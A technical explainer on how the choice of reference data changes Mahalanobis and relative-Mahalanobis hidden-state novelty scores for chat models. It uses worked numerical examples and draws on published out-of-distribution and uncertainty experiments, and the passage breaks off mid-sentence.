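# Choosing the reference data for hidden-state density scores in chat models

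## What a density score measures and why a chat model lacks an obvious reference set

A large language model converts text into vectors before it makes predictions. A hidden-state density score uses these vectors to measure how novel a text is. Researchers fit a probability distribution to the model's vectors for a set of normal examples, then measure how improbable a new vector is under that distribution. They use the scores to flag unfamiliar kinds of input (out-of-distribution detection) and to decide which of the model's answers to withhold (selective generation).

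The normal examples form the reference set, and every score is relative to it. Choosing this set is easy for a model built to do one job. A chat model has no ready-made set, because its developers train it on general text and then tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Whoever builds the detector has to choose one, and that choice determines what counts as novel.

### From text to a score

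A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, the hidden state, which depends on the token and its context. In many chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. A text of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors at every layer, which the detector has to reduce to one number. It can average the vectors and score the average, which gives a sequence-level score, or score each vector and average the scores, which gives a token-level score. The two scores can differ a good deal, because deviations in opposite directions cancel when the vectors are averaged first, while squared distances cannot cancel.

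Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, give the recipe in its plainest form. They wanted to know at which layer of a language model a linguistic oddity first registers. They ran ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with 768 coordinates per hidden state), recorded the hidden state of every token at a given layer, and computed the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those vectors. A new hidden state $h$ then has the Mahalanobis distance

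$$\mathrm{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance, which most papers on language models use. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the reference vectors vary along it. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and variances 4 and 1, the vector (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1 and the vector (0, 2) scores 2²/1 = 4, although both lie two units from the mean. The second vector is more novel because the reference set varies less in that direction.

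MD is a density score because it ranks vectors exactly as a Gaussian distribution would. With $D$ coordinates, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}(h) + \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|.$$

Only the first term depends on $h$, so MD equals the negative log-likelihood up to a factor of two and a constant. The constant depends on the reference set through $\Sigma$, so equal MD values against two reference sets can correspond to different likelihoods. The raw MD value also means little on its own. A vector drawn from the fitted Gaussian has an expected MD of $D$, so an ordinary hidden state with 4,096 coordinates scores about 4,096.

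Li and colleagues concede that hidden states do not always follow a Gaussian. They defend using one because it adds the fewest assumptions to a known mean and covariance. The alternatives they tried, including mixtures of Gaussians, were not significantly better. The fit also needed little data, as accuracy at telling acceptable from unacceptable sentences levelled off at about 1,000 reference sentences of about 15 tokens each.

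That figure does not apply to sequence-level scoring in a larger model. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ vectors has rank at most $n-1$, so 1,000 averaged vectors cannot give an invertible matrix in 4,096 coordinates. The detector's builder must regularise the matrix or reduce the number of coordinates. Robust density estimation (RDE), a relative of MD, reduces the number of coordinates.

The same experiments show that the improbability of a hidden state only loosely matches what people find strange. In the lower layers, high scores mostly reflected rare words, but this effect faded in the higher layers. Grammatical errors and mismatches of meaning raised the score, but sentences that only violated common sense, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, did not raise it at any layer.

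### One training set, or several

Li and colleagues chose their corpus to represent acceptable English. The more usual advice is to fit the distribution to the model's own training data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes density-based methods as approximations of the training distribution and counts the need for access to that data as a drawback.

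That need is easy to meet for a model fine-tuned on one task. Suppose a team continues training a general language model on XSum, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with short summaries. The team has the dataset, its articles resemble the ones the finished model will receive, and the training has pushed the model towards doing well on them. The same dataset therefore records what the model learned in fine-tuning, defines its job and provides a rough sample of what it does well.

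No single dataset is the obvious reference set for a chat model. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how one recent model family was trained in stages: pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer contexts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Someone building a detector could take "training distribution" to mean the data from almost any of these stages.

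Most of a chat model's training data is general pretraining text. A Gaussian fitted to the hidden states from that text would have to cover news, code, forum posts and much else, so little fluent text would look unusual. A plain request in a chat format might even stand out, since few web pages are written that way.

Supervised fine-tuning uses instruction data, which pairs user requests with responses. This data seems closer to what a chat model handles in use, but it still mixes very different tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe and reports 2.1 million examples, including about 302,000 from a collection of chatbot conversations, 228,000 on the use of software tools and 186,000 Python programming exercises. If those groups occupy separate regions of the hidden-state space, the mean of a single Gaussian may fall between them, where few real examples lie.

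Preference tuning further complicates the choice of reference data. The same recipe has 150,000 pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, and training moves the model towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. Both are training data, but if the reference set included both, answers that the developers tried to train out would count as normal.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses itself and receives a reward for good ones. The prompts may be stored in a file, but the responses change as the model changes, so there is no fixed set of responses to sample. The prompts can also change after release. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that a model's outputs influence its users, who adapt their prompts in turn.

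*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) attributes the blurred line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the breadth of web-scale training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) first avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos should be new to it. Nobody outside the developer can be that sure of what is new to a commercial chat model.

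*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons against using pretraining data as the reference. This data is extremely large and usually unpublished. Even if it were available, the model would probably perform unevenly on it, and badly on some tasks.

The size of the data is the smallest of these obstacles, since a random sample is enough to estimate a mean and a covariance. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle because it prevents outsiders from drawing that sample. They can use a public web corpus instead, but they cannot check how closely it matches the original data.

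Publishing all the pretraining data would not solve the problem of uneven performance. A hidden state can lie well within the pretraining distribution and still belong to a task the model does poorly, in which case a low score is falsely reassuring. This matters only if the score is meant to predict errors, not if it is simply meant to show whether the model has seen such text before. Vazhentsev and colleagues want to predict errors, and they fit the distribution to tokens from responses judged correct.

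In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) still define MD as the distance from "the distribution of training representations". They don't say which training stage supplies these representations, although they stress that one model will translate, summarise or answer questions depending on the prompt.

In experiments, "training data" often means the data used to fit the density score rather than to train the language model. Vashurin and colleagues reserve 1,000 examples from the training portion of each benchmark dataset and fit the density scores to those. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, likewise set aside 1,000 examples per task. Such a collection is better called a task calibration set, since it is used to fit the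 score whether or not the language model ever trained on it.

### Three questions for one formula

Specifying what the score is for resolves much of the disagreement about reference sets. A score can indicate whether an input is unlike the model's training data, unlike the inputs a particular deployment expects, or unlike the cases the model gets right. The formula for MD is the same for all three purposes, but the reference set is, respectively, a sample of training text, a sample of expected traffic, or a set of cases with verified answers. *LPDS* (2026) takes the third approach and fits a Gaussian only to variations of a problem that the model solved.

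Suppose a customer asks a bank's customer-service chat model for a sonnet about overdrafts. The model has almost certainly trained on many sonnets and may write a decent one, but the bank didn't expect the request. Another customer asks what fee applied to a certain account in 1987, and the model invents a figure. That question is typical of both the training data and the requests the bank expects. A detector that flags the sonnet but passes the invented fee is useful if the bank wants to keep conversations on topic, but not if it wants to catch false answers.

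Using verified answers as the reference helps with the second job only if the hidden states of wrong answers lie further from that reference than those of right answers, and this has to be measured.

### Two ways to grade a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures that recur in the experiments. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel (or wrong) example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal (or right) one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives four answers with density scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the first and third are wrong. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (9 against 7, 9 against 3, and 5 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.75.

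The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures what a user gains by discarding the highest-scoring answers first. It tracks the average quality of the answers that remain as more are thrown away, and compares the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for the best possible order. For the same four answers, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

| Answers rejected | Highest density score first | Best possible order | Random order (expected) |
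|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Taking the averages as the areas gives

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{0.667-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

The density score thus achieves 57% of the possible gain over random rejection. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it does worse. When quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, AUROC requires a cut-off between good and bad answers. Vashurin and colleagues favour PRR partly because earlier work had set that cut-off rather arbitrarily. PRR evaluates a score only as a predictor of answer quality, whereas AUROC can evaluate it on any of the three questions, given suitable labels.

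*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for image classifiers, a method's good results on one question may be little guide to its results on another. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used MD to detect dogs, which the network had never seen. The AUROC was 0.537. Cats and dogs overlapped in the network's internal features because its training never required it to tell them apart. A chat model learns far richer features than a three-class network, so this figure does not transfer, but in a chat model too, distance from the training features is not the same as absence from the training data.

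For language models, the clearest gap is between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers. Vashurin and colleagues say density-based methods are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But when they grouped their answer-quality results by output length, the PRR of MD ranged from −0.48 to 0.12 across the groups, compared with 0.26 to 0.71 for the probability the model assigned to its own answer. These tests used base models without instruction tuning.

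Agnimo and colleagues tested three chat models from 2023 on four tasks and found similar results. Out of 46 estimators, MD and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts the MD to a broad background set, each ranked among the worst five in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. They suggest that a model produces false answers by the same process as true ones, so the false ones need not have atypical hidden states. They present this explanation as plausible rather than proven, and say that the data used for the fit and the choice of background corpus, among other factors, may also have affected the results.

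## A worked example of how the reference set changes which inputs score as novel

Suppose a chat model's hidden states had only two coordinates, each with a plain meaning, which real coordinates rarely have. The first tracks format and is near 0 for running prose and near 4 for a message typed to a chatbot. The second tracks topic and is near 0 for everyday subjects and further from 0, in either direction, for specialised ones. The person building the detector has three candidate reference sets, all invented for this example.

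| Reference set | Mean (format, topic) | Variance of format | Variance of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | (4, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| Web text | (0, 0) | 4 | 16 |
| Trivia calibration set | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Instruction data is all conversational but covers many topics. Web text covers a wider range of topics and is mostly prose, though forum threads and question pages vary its format. The trivia set is a task calibration set of short chat questions on everyday subjects. Format and topic are uncorrelated in all three sets, so MD adds the squared distances along the two axes, each divided by the variance along that axis.

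Three inputs arrive. One user pastes a passage from a web page with no request attached, at (0, 2). Another asks about a rare disease, at (4, 6), and another asks an ordinary trivia question, at (4, 0). Against instruction data, the pasted passage scores

$$\frac{(0-4)^2}{1}+\frac{(2-0)^2}{9}\approx 16.4.$$

The same sum gives the other eight scores.

| Input | MD, instruction data | MD, web text | MD, trivia set |
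|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted web passage (0, 2) | 16.4 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Rare medical question (4, 6) | 4 | 6.25 | 36 |
| Trivia question (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

### Why the three orders differ

When instruction data is the reference set, the pasted passage scores as the most novel input by a wide margin. It lies four units from the mean on format, where instruction data hardly varies. The medical question lies six units from the mean on topic, but it scores lower because instruction data varies nine times as much on topic as on format.

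When the reference set is web text, the passage becomes the least novel of the three, since most web text is prose. The trivia question now scores 4 only because it is in chat form. The medical question scores highest because both its chat form and its subject are unusual.

The instruction and trivia sets have the same mean, so they rank the inputs differently only because the variance of topic is 9 in the instruction set and 1 in the trivia set. If that variance is $v$, the medical question scores $36/v$ and the passage scores $16+4/v$, so the two tie at $v=2$. The medical question ranks first when the variance is below 2, and the passage ranks first when it is above 2. Adding questions on law and chemistry to the trivia set could therefore reverse the order even if the mean stayed the same.

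These differences change what a detector flags. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 5% of draws have an MD above 5.99. With that cut-off, a detector fitted to instruction data flags only the passage, one fitted to web text flags only the medical question, and one fitted to the trivia set flags both.

The choice of reference set also changes the detector's AUROC. If the aim is to catch pasted documents, the passage counts as novel and the two questions count as normal. The AUROC is 1 with instruction data, 0 with web text and 0.5 with the trivia set. If the aim is to catch specialised questions, the AUROCs are 0.5, 1 and 1 respectively.

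All nine scores correctly measure distance from their reference sets, and none would change if the model could answer detailed questions about the rare disease correctly but got the trivia question wrong.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar reversal on real data, using a detector that fits one Gaussian to the 77-number signatures of its training examples. The detector scored 0.326, below chance, when the benchmark labelled a class called Memo as novel even though Memo examples were in the fitted set. It scored 0.911 when Memo was removed from training. The first score was low because the detector correctly ranked the Memo examples as familiar, which the benchmark counted as an error.

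### Pooling several sources

Since each source leaves something out, the builder might combine them and fit one Gaussian to the mixture. An example with one coordinate shows the risk. Two groups of equal size are centred at −5 and +5, each with variance 1. Each centre lies 5 units from the pooled mean of 0, which adds 25 to the variance, for a total of 26. The point 0 has an MD of 0 even though there are almost no examples there, while each group centre, where examples are densest, has an MD of 25/26, or about 0.96.

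The pooled Gaussian therefore assigns the empty point at 0 about 1.6 times the density of a group centre. In the actual mixture, the density at a group centre is about 134,000 times the density at 0. The pooled Gaussian also extends too far beyond the groups. Only 5% of draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian score above 3.84. To score that high here, an input must lie almost 10 units from 0, which is five standard deviations beyond the nearer group's centre.

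The general rule is that

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

The within-group part is the average of the groups' covariance matrices, weighted by group size. The between-group part is the covariance of the group means around the overall mean. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) uses this decomposition to compare two distances for a main group contaminated by clusters of outliers. The first uses the pooled mean and the total covariance, and the second uses the main group's mean and the within-group covariance. In the example above, the empty point scores 0 by the pooled distance and 25 by the within-group distance from either centre.

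An equal mixture of instruction data and web text has mean (2, 0). Its within-group variances are 2.5 for format and 12.5 for topic, and the gap between the two means adds 4 to the format variance, for a total of 6.5. The passage now scores 0.94, the medical question 3.5 and the trivia question 0.62, so the 5.99 cut-off flags none of them. An input at (2, 0), halfway between prose and chat, scores 0.

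The proportions of the mixture also affect the ranking. With 90% web text and 10% instruction data, the passage scores 0.29, the trivia question 2.5 and the medical question 4.9. This is the same order as with web text alone, whereas the equal mixture produced the same order as the trivia set. Anyone who combines sources is therefore choosing their shares, even if they simply use all the data available. It is an empirical question whether real hidden states form groups far enough apart for this to matter.

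One remedy is to fit several Gaussians. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the standard version for image classifiers. This version computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then uses the smallest MD to any class as the score. With this method, in the example with groups at −5 and +5, the empty point scores 25 and the group centres score 0.

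This requires group labels, which come with a classifier's training data but not with web text. Clustering can supply them, but then someone has to choose the number of clusters. The method also assumes that all groups share one covariance. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a way to check this by comparing the differences between the classes' estimated covariances with those that sampling error alone would produce. Using a separate covariance for each group avoids the assumption but requires enough examples in every group. It also favours broad groups, because MD leaves out the part of the Gaussian likelihood that penalises a large covariance.

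Adding groups also makes it more likely that a novel input lies near one of them. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) studied chatbots that sort requests into known intents, such as setting an alarm. When the number of known intents rose from 3 to 20, the distance from an unfamiliar request to the nearest intent's centre fell by 20%, and unfamiliar requests became harder to detect. Each set of intents had its own newly trained model, so the extra centres may not account for the whole change.

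Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids fitting any groups. It measures the distance from a new hidden state to, for example, the tenth-closest reference vector, so a point in an empty region scores high wherever the overall mean lies. The detector has to store the reference vectors and search them for each new input. Storing 10,000 hidden states of 4,096 coordinates takes about 41 million numbers, compared with about 17 million for a covariance matrix, and the total grows with every example added. The builder must also choose the number of neighbours and a way to scale the coordinates.

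If the reference set is narrow, the flexibility of the nearest-neighbour method may not help. *LPDS* compares the two methods on variations of a single maths problem, using responses that reached the right answer as the reference set. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MD predicted wrong answers on school-level problems with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. MD also did better on financial problems (0.74 against 0.65) and engineering problems (0.78 against 0.67). A set of solutions to one problem probably has little of the group structure that makes pooling harmful.

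In many dimensions, points near the centre of a Gaussian are atypical, even when the data has no separate groups. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) points out that draws from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions concentrate around a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 coordinates, the radius is 64, and the MD of draws averages about 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. An input exactly at the mean would score 0, about 45 standard deviations below that average, but a detector that flags only high scores would treat it as the most ordinary input possible.

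### Too few examples for the number of coordinates

The worked example took the means and variances as known, but a real detector has to estimate them from $n$ reference vectors with $d$ coordinates each. When $n$ is no greater than $d$, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the scores depend partly on how the builder works around this.

Suppose the builder has only a few instruction examples, and all of them have a format value of 4. The estimated variance of format is then 0, while that of topic is still 9. A pseudo-inverse inverts the covariance matrix only in the directions where the reference set varies and ignores the others. *Igeood* (2022) uses it because the covariance of a network's hidden layer is often not of full rank. With a pseudo-inverse, the pasted passage scores 4/9, or 0.44, even though no reference example has a similar format.

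Shrinkage has the opposite effect here. It blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix,

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I,$$

where the trace divided by $d$ is the average variance and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With $\alpha=0.1$ the variance of format becomes 0.45, and the same passage scores 36. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. That is a sensible target for estimating a covariance, but it need not give the best separation between normal and novel inputs.

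The choice of repair still matters when the matrix has an inverse. Applied to the original instruction data, with variances of 1 and 9, different repairs give these scores:

| Treatment of the covariance | Pasted passage | Medical question | Trivia question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha=0.1$ | 11.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha=0.8$ | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Keep only the topic axis | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0 |

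Strong shrinkage makes the variances nearly equal, so the ranking approaches that of ordinary distance. The medical question ranks above the passage once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.58. The last row is a small case of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the reference set varies most and drops those where it varies least, where an unusual value would have raised MD the most. The image-classifier study of class covariances kept 128 of 768 components to speed up computation.

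Another option is to keep only the diagonal of the matrix, as *MMDCP* (2025) does in its outlier detector. This needs far less data but ignores correlations, so it can miss unusual combinations of values. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives an example with 20 groups of measurements on two correlated quantities. Two groups fell outside the joint limits, although neither quantity was unusual alone, because the quantities did not rise together as they usually do.

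Talur and colleagues tested the effect of sample size with RoBERTa, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. They fine-tuned it on five examples per intent, then varied only the number of examples used to estimate the covariance matrix. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests rose from 0.850 with 60 examples to 0.989 with about 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, which are too few to make the 768-by-768 matrix invertible. The missing inverse therefore only partly explains the lower AUROC with few examples, and a singular matrix that covers more of the important directions can work well.

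Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without extra data. With five examples per intent and $\alpha=0.1$, it raised the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944 on the same dataset and from 0.766 to 0.902 on the SNIPS dataset. Keeping only the diagonal did about as well (0.939 and 0.905). When Talur and colleagues had 1,500 examples from 150 intents, shrinkage made no difference (0.961 with or without it). These results come from a small fine-tuned classifier, so the same $\alpha$ may not suit a chat model, where the shortage of examples can be much greater. *LPDS* fits its Gaussian to at most 200 averaged hidden states, each with between 3,072 and 8,192 coordinates depending on the model. At 4,096 coordinates, the reference set has no variance in at least 3,897 directions.

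More reference examples would not solve every problem with high dimensions. Archimbaud and colleagues prove that if outliers differ from normal points in only a few directions, the expected gap between their MDs stays fixed as coordinates are added, while the random spread of that gap grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. A shift of five standard deviations in one direction raises MD by 25 on average. This gives an AUROC of 0.999 in two dimensions but only about 0.58 in 4,096, even when the covariance is known exactly. A change of format or topic probably moves a real hidden state in many directions, which would make it easier to detect. The result is still a good reason to reduce the number of coordinates, provided the builder keeps the ones that separate outliers from normal points.

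### Thresholds need examples held out from the fit

With more examples than coordinates the matrix has an inverse, but the scores of the fitted examples are still misleading. Their average MD is always

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,d,$$

whatever the data look like, because the same vectors determine the mean and covariance used to score them. For 10,000 vectors with 4,096 coordinates it is about 4,096, exactly what the theory predicts for normal inputs, so the fit appears sound.

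New vectors from the same Gaussian score much higher. Their expected MD is

$$\frac{(n+1)(n-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}\,d,$$

which is about 6,940 for the same $n$ and $d$. Error in the estimated mean accounts for almost none of the increase. Nearly all of it comes from the covariance matrix, which underestimates the variance in some directions by chance. Taking the inverse magnifies these errors, and on average the inverse is too large by a factor of $(n-1)/(n-d-2)$, here about 1.69.

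Quality-control engineers handle this by setting separate limits for measurements used in the fit and for later ones. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* bases the first limit on a beta distribution and the second on an F distribution, and the means of those distributions give the two formulas above. *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), part of the documentation for the commercial statistics package JMP, makes the same distinction.

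The gap closes slowly as the reference set grows. With 4,096 coordinates the formulas give:

| Reference vectors | Mean MD, fitted vectors | Mean MD, new vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,705 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 4,462 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 |

The gap between the scores of new normal examples and fitted ones is much smaller in models whose hidden states have fewer coordinates. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fitted their score to 100,000 examples, using a translation model with 512 coordinates. By the same formulas, new normal examples would score about 515 on average, and fitted ones 512.

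A threshold taken from the scores of the fitted examples can fail completely. With 10,000 vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, those scores have a standard deviation of about 70 and a 99th percentile of about 4,260. New normal vectors average 6,940, with a standard deviation of about 200, so a detector meant to flag 1% of them would flag practically all of them.

The same mistake can make a useless detector look excellent. If an evaluation uses the fitted examples as its normal cases and new text as its novel cases, the AUROC will be close to 1 even when both sets come from the same distribution. *LPDS* avoids this by excluding the fitted variations from its later analyses. Reference sets of different sizes cause a related problem, since an input could seem closer to web text than to instruction data only because the web sample was larger.

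The formulas assume independent draws from a Gaussian, but hidden states meet neither condition exactly. Tokens from one text are especially far from independent, so 10,000 tokens from 50 texts carry less information than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts. Measuring the effect of these violations is safer than correcting for it by formula. The builder can set aside whole texts before the fit, score them afterwards and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. If later traffic resembles those texts, the detector will flag about 5% of normal inputs whatever the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 held-out texts, the sampling error in that rate is about 0.7 percentage points.

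The held-out texts need not come from the same source as the reference set. A builder could fit the Gaussian to web text and set the threshold on chat requests, so that ordinary requests no longer trigger false alarms merely because of their format. If those requests followed the instruction-data distribution in the worked example, the 95th percentile of their scores would be above 6.25, and the detector would pass all three inputs, including the pasted passage at 0.25. The new threshold controls the false alarm rate, but the passage still scores lower than the trivia question, and changing that order requires a different reference set.

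## Task data set against web text in fine-tuned summarisation and translation models

A detector can use both a narrow reference set and a broad one by measuring how far an input lies from the task data and subtracting how far it lies from general text. Ren and colleagues at Google Research extended this method to text-generating models in 2022, using a summariser and a translator whose training data they knew. Later work applies the same pairing to chat models. For example, Agnimo and colleagues fit one Gaussian to each task's training examples and another to a single file of C4, a large collection of English web pages.

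### Subtracting the distance to a background

The task data form the foreground set, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The broad data form the background set, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)-(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, introduced this score for classifiers. Their foreground was a Gaussian for each class, and their background was one Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The idea came from earlier work on generative models, which sometimes assign high density to novel inputs. Comparing that density with the density under a background model had improved detection. For two Gaussians, the logarithm of the ratio is

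$$\log\frac{p_0(h)}{p(h)}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}(h)-\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input, so RMD ranks inputs by how much better the background fits them than the foreground does.

In the two-dimensional example, with web text as the background, the scores are:

| Input | RMD, trivia foreground | RMD, instruction foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted web passage (0, 2) | 19.75 | 16.2 |
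| Rare medical question (4, 6) | 29.75 | −2.25 |
| Trivia question (4, 0) | −4 | −4 |

The medical question is in chat form, which is ordinary in both foregrounds and unusual on the web, so its format contributes −4 to its score in both columns. Its specialised topic contributes 36 − 2.25 = 33.75 against the trivia set, but only 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 against instruction data, which covers many subjects. With the same background, the question is therefore the most novel input against the trivia set and fairly ordinary against instruction data.

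Ren and colleagues take a negative score to suggest that an example is relatively close to the task data, and a positive score to suggest that it is novel. Zero is only a rough dividing line because the formula for the density ratio includes the two covariances. In the table, the densities are equal at an RMD of about 2.0 for the instruction foreground and 4.2 for the trivia foreground.

With more coordinates, the dividing line can move a long way. Suppose the background has the same mean as the foreground and twice its variance in each of 1,024 directions. Foreground examples then have an average MD of 1,024 to the foreground and 512 to the background, so their average RMD is +512, even though a typical one has a higher density under the foreground. The position of the dividing line doesn't affect AUROC, but a detector's threshold has to allow for it.

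The subtraction helps because many directions in the hidden-state space do not distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues split MD into contributions from each direction, for an image classifier trained on one set of pictures (CIFAR-100) and tested on another (CIFAR-10). The new pictures stood out only in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to MD for familiar and novel pictures, which made the totals harder to tell apart. Those directions contributed almost nothing to RMD, and using RMD raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

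In the earlier example of a shift along one of 4,096 directions, MD had an AUROC of only about 0.58. If a background had the same mean as the foreground, the same variance in the other 4,095 directions and a larger variance in the shifted direction, RMD would depend on that direction alone and its AUROC would be above 0.999. Real backgrounds don't match the foreground this closely, and errors in the two estimated covariance matrices would leave some of the noise.

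The cancellation can also hide real novelty. Suppose garbled spelling moves a text ten standard deviations along a direction in which both sets have the same mean and variance. This adds 100 to both distances and nothing to RMD. Agnimo and colleagues say the subtraction is meant to do this, so that an input far from both sets gets a small score because it is rare in general rather than foreign to the task. But that description fits only when the sets are about equally broad. If the foreground is narrower, as it is on both axes of the example, RMD keeps rising as an input moves away from both sets. If the background is narrower, RMD eventually falls, so the inputs farthest from both sets are scored as the most familiar.

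### The experiments with XSum and WMT15

Ren and colleagues built the summariser by fine-tuning PEGASUS, a model pretrained for summarisation, on the BBC articles of XSum. For the input score, they averaged the final-layer hidden states of the encoder, which reads the article. For the output score, they averaged those of the decoder, which writes the summary. They fitted the foreground Gaussian to 10,000 XSum examples and the background Gaussian to 10,000 C4 examples.

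The translator was a smaller model trained from scratch on WMT15, a standard collection of English-French sentence pairs. Its foreground was 100,000 WMT15 pairs, and its background was 100,000 pairs from ParaCrawl, which is gathered from the web. The rule was to make the background as general as possible, but its units also had to match the model's. The summariser reads documents, so it got C4 documents, while the translator works on single sentences and got sentence pairs. Matching is sensible because an average over a few tokens usually varies more than an average over hundreds. A background of whole documents could therefore differ in spread from a foreground of sentences because of length rather than subject or style.

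The summariser's test sets included news from other publishers (CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom), stories from Reddit (Reddit TIFU) and casual conversations (ForumSum and SAMSum). The AUROCs against held-out XSum articles were:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
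| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

MD could detect Reddit stories and conversations without a background. The background helped most on inputs from the two news sets, which share much of their subject matter with XSum. The translation model showed similar gains on some quite different material, with RMD raising the input AUROC from 0.737 to 0.957 for passages of the Koran and from 0.668 to 0.943 for noisy Reddit comments.

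Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) reran the summarisation test in *AP-OOD* and found a smaller gain. Input RMD raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.814 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.864 to 0.917 on Newsroom. Hofmann's team used 100,000 XSum examples but only 10,000 from C4. By the sample-size formula, these sample sizes alone inflate the average background distance by about 11% and the foreground distance by about 1%. Ren and colleagues had used samples of equal size, which inflate both distances by the same factor.

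The rerun also suggests that the lack of a background was only part of MD's problem on CNN/DailyMail. Hofmann and colleagues developed a method that learns which tokens to weight instead of averaging them equally. They trained it on XSum examples alone, though they used some of C4 to choose its settings. It reached 0.975 on the CNN/DailyMail inputs, well above RMD, so a better summary of the tokens helped more than a second reference set did.

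### A classifier between the two sets

Once a builder has both a foreground and a background set, there is a more direct way to use them. A classifier can learn to tell the two sets apart, and its preference for the background can serve as the novelty score. Ren and colleagues show that this is closely related to RMD. If the two sets are Gaussian and equally large, the log-odds that $h$ came from the background are half its RMD plus a constant. If their covariances are also equal, the squared terms cancel and

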